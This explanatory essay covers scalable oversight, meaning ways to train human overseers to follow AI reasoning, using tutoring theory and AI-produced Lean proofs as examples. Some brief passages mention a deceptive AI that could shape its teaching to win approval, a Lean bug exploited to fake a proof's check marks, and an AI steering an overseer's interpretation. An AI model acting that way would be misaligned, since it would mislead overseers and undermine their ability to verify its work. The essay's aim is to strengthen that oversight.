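# Helping human overseers understand AI reasoning beyond their current level

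## The problem, and what scaffolding means

AI systems now write proofs, code and research that the people responsible for them often cannot follow. In AI safety, an overseer is someone who has to judge, correct or approve what an AI system does. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. Many of these methods give the overseer better tools, such as a second AI that looks for mistakes. Another option is to teach the overseer in steps, until they can follow more of the reasoning themselves. Psychologists who study tutoring call this kind of help scaffolding, and have written about it for decades.

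### A correct proof that its checkers could not follow

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he released it only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real number was 60,000.

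Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes four checks of the code in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines. He listed the axioms the theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. He replayed every file through Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a step is valid, and then ran a second kernel with a separate codebase. None of these checks found an error. The Lean and Mathlib communities reached the same conclusion in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on 21 November, the day after the release. They also used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

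The proof is correct but hard to understand, even for a specialist with AI help. Rubinstein, who already knew the proof was correct, wrote a guide to it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November the guide ran to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

Suppose someone in this position signs the proof off. Their approval is evidence of correctness only if they would have been less likely to approve a wrong proof, that is, only if this ratio is well above 1:

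$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

An overseer who cannot follow the argument and can judge it only by its general look will approve good and bad work at about the same rate. The ratio is then close to 1, so the overseer's approval is almost no evidence that the work is good. For the Riemann proof the ratio is very large, but only because of the machine checks. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, says that he believes results that Lean has verified, and that believing them is "basically an appeal to authority".

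Lean is a good way to check proofs where it applies, but only around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had none. An overseer who was approving papers they could not follow would presumably have approved those three too. Even when a paper comes with Lean code, someone who understands its claim has to check that the formal statement means the same thing. And most of what overseers have to approve (a change to a large program, a research plan, an argument that a system is safe) has no formal statement to check against.

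Software developers already face the same difficulty. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) use the term "hollow orchestrator" in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* for a developer who still signs off changes but can no longer follow them. They surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, one of whom worried that the chance of missing something rises "as my own domain knowledge gets stale". The survey can't show how common hollow orchestrators are, because it asked what AI had newly made possible and fewer than one in ten of the developers invited replied.

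### Changing the work or changing the overseer

Developers can close the gap between an AI's work and what an overseer can understand in two ways. They can simplify or check the work on the overseer's behalf, with a summary, a shorter proof, a formal checker or an AI critic, or they can raise the overseer's own ability.

Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024) make nearly this distinction among AI tools in general in *AI as Extraherics*. Following the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, they sort existing tools into orthotics (such as auto-completion), which improve performance at a task; prosthetics, which replace an ability the user lacks; and exoskeletons, which extend an ability the user has. They add a fourth kind, AI that poses questions and offers other points of view instead of direct answers, so that users exercise their own thinking while they work.

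In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, the educational researcher Roy Pea (2004) offers a more practical way to tell aid from teaching. He argues that help counts as scaffolding only if the helper withdraws it as the learner improves. This planned withdrawal is called fading, a term Pea traces to a 1989 work by Collins, Brown and Newman. If the help never fades, Pea calls the arrangement "distributed intelligence," in which the person and the tool do the job together and the person alone may be no better at it than before. By this test, an AI-written summary could be scaffolding or distributed intelligence, depending on whether the overseer needs less of such help next time.

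Pea does not think permanent help is bad, and he considers fading "simply out of the question" for many activities that depend on computers. That seems right for 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody will ever check them by eye, and there would be little point in training anyone to. The case for teaching is that tools leave some of the work to the overseer. Someone must decide what to check, notice when a checker has tested something slightly different from what mattered, and judge the work for which no checker exists. These tasks depend on the overseer's own understanding, and teaching is the way to improve it. Teaching is slower than handing over a tool, and nobody knows how much it can improve that understanding.

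### The zone of proximal development

Accounts of the theory behind scaffolding usually start with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Two children may get the same score when they solve problems alone, yet one may be able to solve much harder problems than the other when given a leading question or a first step. Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the gap between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with an adult's guidance or alongside more able peers. He thought that what a child can do with help was the better guide to what to teach next. The standard source is his essay on learning and development at school age, translated by Stanley Mitchell (Vygotsky, 2017).

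The definition sorts tasks into those a learner can do alone, those they can do with help, and those still out of reach with help. For an overseer, this is more useful than a general rating of expertise. Two engineers might both fail to find the flaw in an AI-written program. If one finds it once someone points to the right function and the other still can't, they need different teaching, and it may be unwise to ask the second engineer to approve that program at all. The zone also moves as people learn. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a developer who uses AI to solve a problem slightly beyond their ability, takes the time to understand the solution, and can then judge the next such problem alone. A developer who skips that step will need the same help again and, in the paper's words, be "no better placed to tell whether it was right".

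### Wood, Bruner and Ross and the block pyramid

The term "scaffolding" comes from research on tutoring. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) watched a tutor teach children aged three, four and five to build a pyramid out of wooden blocks, a task that was too hard for them at first. They used "scaffolding" for the process that lets a novice solve a problem they couldn't solve alone. The tutor controls the parts of the task that the child can't yet manage, so the child can concentrate on the parts within reach. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, stresses that the aim was for the child to understand how to build a pyramid, and so need less help the next time, rather than just to finish one. Stone also notes that the 1976 paper doesn't explicitly refer to Vygotsky. Other writers connected scaffolding to his ideas a few years later.

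Wood and his colleagues identified six functions a tutor performs. Choudhuri and colleagues later adapted the tutoring literature to developers who learn from AI, and their scheme has counterparts for four of the six functions.

| Function | What the tutor does for the child | Counterpart for a developer, in Choudhuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Gets the child interested in the task | None |
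| Reduction in degrees of freedom | Takes over part of the task, so that the child faces fewer choices | The AI does the incidental work and leaves the developer the parts that build the skill |
| Direction maintenance | Keeps the child working towards the goal | None |
| Marking critical features | Points out what matters | The AI flags risky parts and hidden assumptions |
| Frustration control | Keeps mistakes from putting the child off | The AI takes questions the developer would hesitate to ask a colleague |
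| Demonstration | Shows a model solution | The AI shows how an expert would approach the problem, and which near misses an expert would reject |

The two blanks are probably there because professionals already have a reason to do the work. That explanation may be too generous for direction maintenance, because a reviewer sixty files into a code change can lose sight of what the change was for.

The 1976 paper also claims that "comprehension of the solution must precede production". A child has to be able to recognise a good solution before they can produce one without help. Overseers mostly need to recognise good solutions, because they judge existing proofs or programs and seldom have to write them. If recognition does come before production, an overseer could become useful well before they could do the AI's work themselves.

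This is encouraging, but the claim covers only the order of the stages, not how long the first one takes. The pyramid was also easy to recognise, since a child can see whether the blocks fit together. With a long proof or a security-critical program, telling right from nearly right is a large part of the difficulty, and people who do it well have often spent years producing such work. An overseer also needs to both recognise sound solutions and catch unsound ones that somebody has polished. These are different abilities, and the block-building task, as far as the published accounts go, called mainly for the first.

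### Tutoring programs and the size of an effect

Much of the later evidence on tutoring comes from software. An intelligent tutoring system is a program that follows a learner's work step by step and gives hints and feedback based on a model of the task and of the learner. The usual criterion, from the researcher Kurt VanLehn, is that the program must at least have an "inner loop", meaning that it responds to the steps within a problem, not just to the final answer. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2025) describe one type, the example-tracing tutor, which compares each of a student's steps with stored, generalised examples of solutions and can accept several different strategies.

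Researchers report how well such teaching works as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average).

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of taught group} - \text{mean of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the comparison group averages 60 points on a test, the taught group averages 66.6 and the standard deviation is 10, then $d$ is 0.66. If scores in both groups follow a bell-shaped normal curve with the same spread, about 75% of the comparison group scores less than 0.66 standard deviations above that group's mean. So a learner who would have been at the 50th percentile moves to about the 75th percentile of the comparison group.

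The number measures a learner relative to other learners. This matters for oversight because a person can rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile of a group in which nobody can follow the proof.

Effect sizes also help identify implausibly good results. In 1978 Wood and two other colleagues tested a rule drawn from the earlier work, that a tutor should give more help after a failure and less after a success. The study had 32 three-year-olds in four groups of eight. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives the reported effect sizes as 3.25 to 5.69. Even the lowest would lift a median child above 99.9% of the comparison group, which is hard to believe of any teaching method. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 children, and those taught by the rule did no better than the others. This is strong evidence against the mechanical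 rule, at least for three-year-olds, whose attention wandered. The experiment didn't test the six functions, and it provides little evidence about adults. The 1976 paper described one tutor at work, so it is best used as a vocabulary for planning help, and evidence that help works must come from elsewhere.

### How an overseer differs from a pupil

A school tutor teaches something that some human already knows, so someone can write the answer key or supply the examples that an example-tracing tutor needs. For the newest AI work, that person may not exist. Rubinstein could not look up the thirteen missing arguments in a textbook, and the only complete source was the Lean code he was trying to understand.

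The pupil also does not have to judge the tutor. A child learning fractions can trust that the teacher knows fractions because a school has vouched for that. An overseer may be learning from an AI system in order to decide whether to approve that same system's work. Choudhuri and colleagues note that Vygotsky's account assumes a reliable guide, whereas AI can supply skill beyond what it can reliably judge. The system's explanation may contain the same mistake as its work, and a deceptive system could teach in whatever way makes approval most likely.

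Formal checking removes part of this problem. Once Lean has certified a proof, the overseer can study it much as a student studies a textbook theorem, knowing that the result is true. But the overseer will be reading an English account of the code, written with an AI's help, and Lean has certified only the code.

For these reasons, studies of tutoring apply only partly to overseers. They can show how much people learn from step-by-step help when the content is correct. But in a typical study, the researchers know the answers beforehand and the pupils have no reason to doubt what they are told, so a high final score doesn't show that the pupils would have noticed if the tutor were wrong.

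## Deciding what the overseer must be able to do

Anyone teaching an overseer first has to decide what the overseer should be able to do at the end. "Understand the proof" is too vague, because "understand" can mean anything from having read a summary to being able to prove the next theorem. A better target is a task that someone else can watch the overseer do.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

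The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that this is what understanding amounts to anyway. He starts from the fact that mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, so they must want something from a proof besides the knowledge that the theorem holds. One of his examples is an old result: if two whole numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 8² + 1². One proof is a line of school algebra:

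$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2+(ad+bc)^2$$

Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they agree, but the calculation gives no clue where the right-hand side came from. The second proof uses complex numbers. It defines the norm of $a+bi$ as $N(a+bi)=a^2+b^2$ and shows that norms multiply:

$$N(\alpha\beta)=N(\alpha)\,N(\beta)$$

The theorem follows immediately, and the mysterious right-hand side turns out to be the norm of the product. Both proofs establish the same fact, but a reader of the second also learns an idea that number theorists use constantly.

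Avigad quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people who study a proof want to know both whether its steps are correct and "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". Someone can therefore check a proof line by line without understanding it. Avigad proposes describing understanding in terms of abilities. For example, a teacher who is asked what they mean by saying that a student understands complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply.

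This suits oversight because we can't observe an overseer's understanding directly, but we can set them tasks. But people can rehearse for tasks, so a narrow set could reward practice at the test. Avigad also accepts that the relevant abilities are vague and depend on context. He is writing about mathematics in general, so someone still has to choose the abilities that matter for a particular overseer.

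### A ladder of targets

Six abilities cover most of what an overseer might need. Here they are in rough order of difficulty, with the two-squares theorem as the example:

1. **Confirm that a check passed.** The overseer can establish that Lean accepted the proof, and which axioms it used.
2. **Follow each step.** The overseer can multiply out both sides and see that they agree.
3. **Predict a new case.** The overseer can say whether the claim also holds for sums of three squares. (It doesn't. If zero counts as a square, 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares, but 15 is not.) When the work comes from an AI agent, the task is to predict what the agent will do in a situation the overseer hasn't seen.
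4. **Find a planted error.** Someone changes the last bracket to $(ad-bc)^2$, and the overseer notices that the formula is now wrong.
5. **Explain the argument to a colleague.** The overseer can say, without notes, why complex numbers help, and can answer questions about it.
6. **Extend it.** The overseer can find and prove the matching result for numbers of the form $a^2+2b^2$.

Even the first rung takes some knowledge. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short piece of Lean code that seemed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, complete with the check marks that signal an accepted proof. The code exploited a bug in how Lean handled a request for a slice of text at an extremely distant position. Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled program gave the whole text, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction.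 The bug was outside Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers soon fixed it. An overseer who looked only for check marks would have accepted the proof, but printing the list of axioms would have shown a fourth entry beside the three standard ones, a sign that the proof also relied on the compiler.

For the third rung, Jérémie Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a test in which an AI agent records, with each important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. Suppose an agent reports that it kept the newer version of a file because the older one referred to a part of the system that no longer exists. A reader can infer that the agent would have kept the older version if that reference had still worked, and can test that inference. Lumbroso scores a record by how well a second reader can use it to predict the agent's behaviour when circumstances change.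 His examples come from his own projects and have no comparison group, so the test is promising but doesn't have much evidence behind it yet.

An overseer can have one ability without another. An operator who has watched an agent for months may predict its behavior well without being able to follow any of its code. A reviewer may follow and agree with every step of a polished argument and still miss the flaw. Trainers should therefore test for the ability the job needs rather than infer it from success at a different one.

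### Tao's pipeline for mathematics

Mathematicians face a similar choice of goals. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) starts with a simple goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way it could be met and still leave him dissatisfied. He ends up with a pipeline of five stages.

The first stage is generation, in which a person or an AI produces a proof. Generation alone would produce many wrong proofs, so the second stage is verification, by experts or by a program such as Lean. But a verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI, so the third stage is exposition, in which someone writes the proof up so that others can follow it. Tao finds current AI tools mixed at exposition because they often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new idea. He also warns that a write-up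 can be too polished to learn from.

The fourth stage is acceptance, in which other mathematicians digest the result, referee it and begin to use it in their own work. Authors and their tools can encourage this but can't do it for them. In the last stage, mathematicians incorporate the result into the standard theory of the field. They restate it in its natural generality, find a better proof and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

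AI speeds up the early stages most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up waiting for the later ones. This has already begun. The Erdős problems database, a public website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, holds dozens of AI-written proofs. Tao thinks many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them. In several cases, the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so either. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof appeared, Tao also warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain.

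His own rule is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. Even after a formal check, he regards a proof as incomplete until someone can explain it properly. That puts the requirement at the fifth rung. This makes sense for mathematics, where understanding is much of what people want. But an overseer may not always need to understand that much. Someone who only has to decide whether to rely on a theorem may need to know just that it is true and what it covers.

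### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep, while working with AI, for their oversight to be meaningful. Below the threshold, the person can still sign things off but can't work out what happened when something goes wrong.

The definition rests on three capacities:

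- Verification means being able to test an output and find unsupported steps or contradictions, even when the writing is fluent.
- Reconstruction means being able to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without an AI summary.
- Boundary awareness means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or calling for help.

An overseer needs all three, because strength in one doesn't make up for the lack of another. The paper's abstract lists a different set of three dimensions: verification capacity, "comprehension-preserving interaction" and institutional scaffolds. Only the first is an ability, while the other two are ways to maintain people's abilities. For example, software can ask users for their assumptions before it shows an answer, and an employer can give reviewers time to rebuild an argument themselves.

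An overseer needs far less than mastery. A developer doesn't have to remember a programming language's syntax, but has to know what must always stay true in the program and how it could fail. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this knowledge without AI help, for example by asking developers to diagnose an inserted bug or doctors to review patient charts with planted errors. Verification therefore sits near the fourth rung and reconstruction near the fifth. Boundary awareness is closest to prediction, since the overseer has to foresee where the AI's abilities will fall short.

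This is a position paper, with no experiment and no measured threshold for any job. Its claim that oversight collapses suddenly rather than declining gradually also rests on argument. If the decline is gradual, there is no natural threshold, and employers will have to decide how many missed errors they can accept.

### The case that overseers need not understand

There is a good case that overseers can do without understanding most of an AI's reasoning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight of very capable systems has to work even when the overseer can't reproduce the reasoning. A method that works only for people who understand the AI's reasoning will stop working once the reasoning gets hard enough.

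Machine-checked proofs already meet this requirement in mathematics. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write a version of the proof in 13 million lines of Lean. Lean accepted it on the three standard axioms, and another program confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of it. According to Anthropic, humans wrote no mathematics for it and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Nobody has to follow the proof's 29,500 intermediate theorems to know the result is true, and human reading would be a slower and less reliable check.

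With the right help, non-experts may also be able to judge AI work without first learning the subject. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early test of this. It used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenters choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experimenters afterwards compare the results with an expert standard.

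Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other, QuALITY, had questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to deal with. They could question a chatbot freely.

| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57 | 49 |
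| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| Participants with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

With the model, the participants scored higher than either they or the model did alone. This took almost no learning, as their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

Only ten people took part, and the researchers dropped the best performer on each task for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. Most worryingly, when the participants' pooled vote on MMLU gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time. Some participants also accepted false claims because they sounded plausible. The model's help made people more accurate, but they couldn't reliably tell when it had failed. The model was also far weaker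 than today's, so the study now matters mostly for its design.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to a more realistic task, in which a non-expert wants a website but can't write professional requirements for it. Their system splits the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system then revises the rest of the tree to fit the answer. When no decisions are left, it writes the requirements document.

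The researchers scored each document by the share of items in a hidden target document that it satisfied. They ran 37 cases, with one language model playing the user and another judging the results. Compared with ordinary chat, the tree raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.55 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, from 0.50 to 0.67 with GPT-5, and from 0.57 to 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The headline 54% improvement is the relative gain for Gemini alone. For Claude, the gain was about 9% over chat and less than 4% over Claude Code, which wrote its document without asking the user anything.

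Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues say the method isn't meant for safety-critical work. It also tests users on something they already know, which is what they want. Nobody asked them to catch a mistake in the AI's work, so the study supports letting non-experts set requirements but provides little evidence for letting them approve the result. Practice also lags behind research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes testing people's understanding directly, found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

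### What a proof checker leaves to people

Even with a machine-checked proof, someone has to know whether the formal statement is the right one. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the first thing needed was for someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. The proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than the one people cared about. Nobody had noticed the omission until Aristotle found the solution.

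Such mismatches aren't rare. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 20 research papers on mathematical optimization into Lean. All 20 translations compiled with no gaps in the proofs, and another agent compared the formal statements with the papers. Human experts then checked 494 formal items against the original papers and found that 21, about 4%, didn't faithfully express the source. In the worst paper, 6 of 24 items didn't. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists typical translation errors, such as leaving out an assumption, adding a condition, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion. A trainer could plant these errors to test whether an overseer can read formal statements.

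AI can do some of this reviewing too. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could tell if 197 formal statements from real projects matched the mathematical claims they were meant to express. The best model judged 83% correctly, compared with 56% for calling every statement a mismatch. Another AI model supplied the initial reference answers, and a human reviewed only the cases it was unsure about, so the true accuracy could be somewhat different. Models will probably improve at this, but for now they miss errors that people can find. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-review, and the agent kept rewriting its attempted proofs until a human found counterexamples.

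Even on this reply, an overseer needs to understand only the statement and its definitions, not the proof, which is usually much longer. Qiu and colleagues cite a project on Brownian motion in which a tool cut 227 linked items down to 14 that a person should review. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) likewise separates human review of the statements from the machine check of the proofs. Reviewing the statement was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because Mathlib already contained a trusted version to compare against, which a new theorem would not have.

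*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a similar division for code, in which people review the short, stable decisions and contracts that every change must satisfy, and machines check the changes against them. This recommendation is an opinion, and it can only work for requirements that someone has written down in a form machines can check.

Someone also has to know what follows from a true statement. Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that a program never sends data outside a company's network. The proof covers only the network described in its formal statement. If the company later adds a connection that isn't in that description, the proof is still valid but the guarantee no longer applies, and only a person who knows what the theorem assumed will realise this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, argues more generally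 that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when they should. An AI can also influence this judgement without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that an overseer may reach the right verdict on a claim and still adopt an interpretation that the AI chose for them.

So the target depends on the decision. Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. By trying each task the app was meant to support, he could judge whether it served its purpose. He could read and question the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but he couldn't verify them, so he could not have judged whether the app was secure enough to approve. The table gives the lowest rung that seems sufficient for some common decisions. These are untested judgements, and an overseer should aim higher when a mistake would do more harm.

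| Decision | Lowest sufficient rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on a machine-checked proof whose formal statement experts have already vetted | Confirm that the check passed | The checker covers the proof, and the overseer reads the list of axioms |
| Rely on a machine-checked proof of a new statement | Confirm that the check passed, and find a planted error in the statement | A proof can pass even when the statement lacks an important condition |
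| Approve a short calculation or a routine change | Follow each step | The whole argument is in view |
| Let an agent work unsupervised, or widen its permissions | Predict what it will do in a new case | The overseer won't be there to approve each action |
| Approve security-critical code, or a proof with no formal check | Find a planted error | The main danger is a mistake in work that looks good |
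| Sign a safety argument that other people will rely on | Explain the argument to a colleague | Other people will have questions, and the overseer has to answer for it |
| Take over when the AI fails, or direct research that builds on its result | Extend the argument | The overseer has to go beyond what the AI has already done |

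## Finding out what the overseer already knows

Once the trainer has chosen a target, they have to find out how far the overseer is from it. A job title or a degree is a poor guide, because a person can have one ability and lack another. Designers of tutoring systems deal with this by splitting a subject into small skills and estimating the learner's ability in each one separately.

### Skills and their prerequisites

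These small units are usually called knowledge components. LearnLab's *Knowledge component* uses this as a general term for concepts, principles, facts and skills, and notes that someone may have a component without being able to put it into words. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives the algebra example of solving $aX = b$ for $X$ by dividing both sides by $a$. A list of units this small gets long. According to *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, a tutor that taught students to write short programs needed several hundred rules.

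Some skills depend on others, and knowledge space theory describes these dependencies mathematically. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, write $p \preceq q$ when anyone who has mastered $q$ must also have mastered $p$. A knowledge state is a set $K$ of skills that contains all its own prerequisites:

$$q \in K \ \text{ and } \ p \preceq q \ \Rightarrow \ p \in K$$

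The outer fringe of $K$ contains the skills a person in that state is ready to learn next:

$$K^{O} = \{\, q \notin K : K \cup \{q\} \text{ is also a knowledge state} \,\}$$

Suppose an overseer must be able to restate a formal theorem in words before they can spot a missing assumption in it, and that restating it requires reading quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") and looking up definitions. These four skills have 16 possible combinations, but only six satisfy the prerequisites and so are knowledge states. If an overseer can only read quantifiers, the one skill in their outer fringe is looking up definitions. Practice at finding missing assumptions wouldn't help them yet.

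The outer fringe is a rough formal version of the zone of proximal development, although it leaves out how much help the person will need. The map also saves testing time, since someone who reliably spots missing assumptions must have the other three skills. Both the fringe and this inference depend on the map being right.

### Why experts misjudge what novices lack

Experts are often wrong about what beginners find hard, so asking an expert is an unreliable way to map what an overseer already knows. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked algebra problems by difficulty. Some problems were equations, and others put the same kind of question in words or in a story. High school teachers expected the equations to be easiest, because they thought pupils would have to translate a story into an equation before they could solve it.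 But ninth-graders who had taken a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the equations and more than 50% of the verbal problems.

The high school teachers' ranking had a correlation of zero with the pupils' results, while the ranking by middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, had a correlation of 0.73. The high school teachers had in effect assumed that pupils must learn to solve equations before they can solve story problems, but some pupils could solve the story problems and not the equations. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* found the same mistake among 48 trainee teachers, and those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to make it.

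The ranking covered only six kinds of problem, and the two groups of teachers also taught pupils of different ages, so mathematical knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, avoided comparing different groups by following the same people as they learned. In their first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered the questions, saw the correct answers and estimated what share of people would know each answer without studying it. By the third round, their estimates were further off on average, and they were worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. These effects were modest (0.28 and 0.34 standard deviations), and answering trivia questions is very different from reviewing code.

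Tullis and Feder found that as people learned, they relied less on their own experience to judge how hard a question was for others, and that reducing this reliance further didn't help. Their experience had stopped being informative, because someone who already knows the answer doesn't struggle with the question and so misses a sign that it is hard. Earlier studies that Tullis and Feder cite found that warnings and financial incentives don't remove the bias in these judgments either. So telling an expert to think like a beginner probably won't work, and it seems better to watch what learners get wrong.

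Language models also struggle to judge what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to predict how hard exam questions had been for real test-takers. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with actual difficulty, and only 0.13 for medical licensing questions. Greater problem-solving ability didn't reliably help in this test. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34. Models tended to rate questions as easier than they were, and their predictions matched one another more closely than they matched the human results. Telling a model to imagine a weaker student had inconsistent effects, but averaging its predictions across several imagined students raised the overall correlation to 0.35. Newer models may be better at predicting difficulty.

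### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed the standard way to estimate a skill from a learner's answers in the 1990s. Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a person has either learned a skill or not. A tutoring program can't observe which, so it keeps a probability $P(L)$ that the person has learned it and updates this after every answer. The method has four parameters:

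| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, $P(L_0)$ | Probability that the person knew the skill at the start | 0.2 |
| Learning rate, $P(T)$ | Probability of learning it at each attempt, if they haven't yet | 0.15 |
| Slip, $P(S)$ | Probability of a wrong answer from someone who has the skill | 0.1 |
| Guess, $P(G)$ | Probability of a right answer from someone who lacks it | 0.2 |

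After a right answer, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(L \mid \text{right}) = \frac{P(L)\,(1-P(S))}{P(L)\,(1-P(S)) + (1-P(L))\,P(G)}$$

and after a wrong answer,

$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(L)\,P(S)}{P(L)\,P(S) + (1-P(L))\,(1-P(G))}$$

The program then adds the chance that the person learned the skill during the attempt:

$$P(L_{\text{new}}) = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \bigl(1 - P(L \mid \text{answer})\bigr)\,P(T)$$

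The learning step is the same after right and wrong answers, because people can learn from either.

With the values in the table, a first right answer gives $0.18/(0.18+0.16) = 0.53$, and the learning step raises this to $0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.15 = 0.60$. A second right answer raises the estimate to 0.89 and a third to 0.98. The tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe count a skill as mastered at 0.95, so this person can stop after three right answers. If they went on to a fourth question and got it wrong, the estimate would fall to 0.87 and they would need more practice.

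The method also predicts the next answer:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(L)\,(1-P(S)) + (1-P(L))\,P(G)$$

At an estimate of 0.98, this is about 88%. If people whom the program counts as masters get far fewer than 88% of their next questions right, some of the parameters are wrong.

### How little an approval reveals

Now suppose the overseer only has to approve or reject a piece of work. Someone with no understanding can be right half the time by tossing a coin, so the guess parameter rises to 0.5, while the other three parameters stay the same.

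| Right answers in a row | Estimate with guess 0.2 | Estimate with guess 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.98 (mastered) | 0.79 |
| 4 | | 0.89 |
| 5 | | 0.945 |
| 6 | | 0.97 (mastered) |

It now takes six right answers instead of three. Before the learning step, each right answer multiplies the odds that the person has the skill by

$$\frac{1-P(S)}{P(G)}$$

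which is 4.5 when the guess parameter is 0.2 and only 1.8 when it is 0.5.

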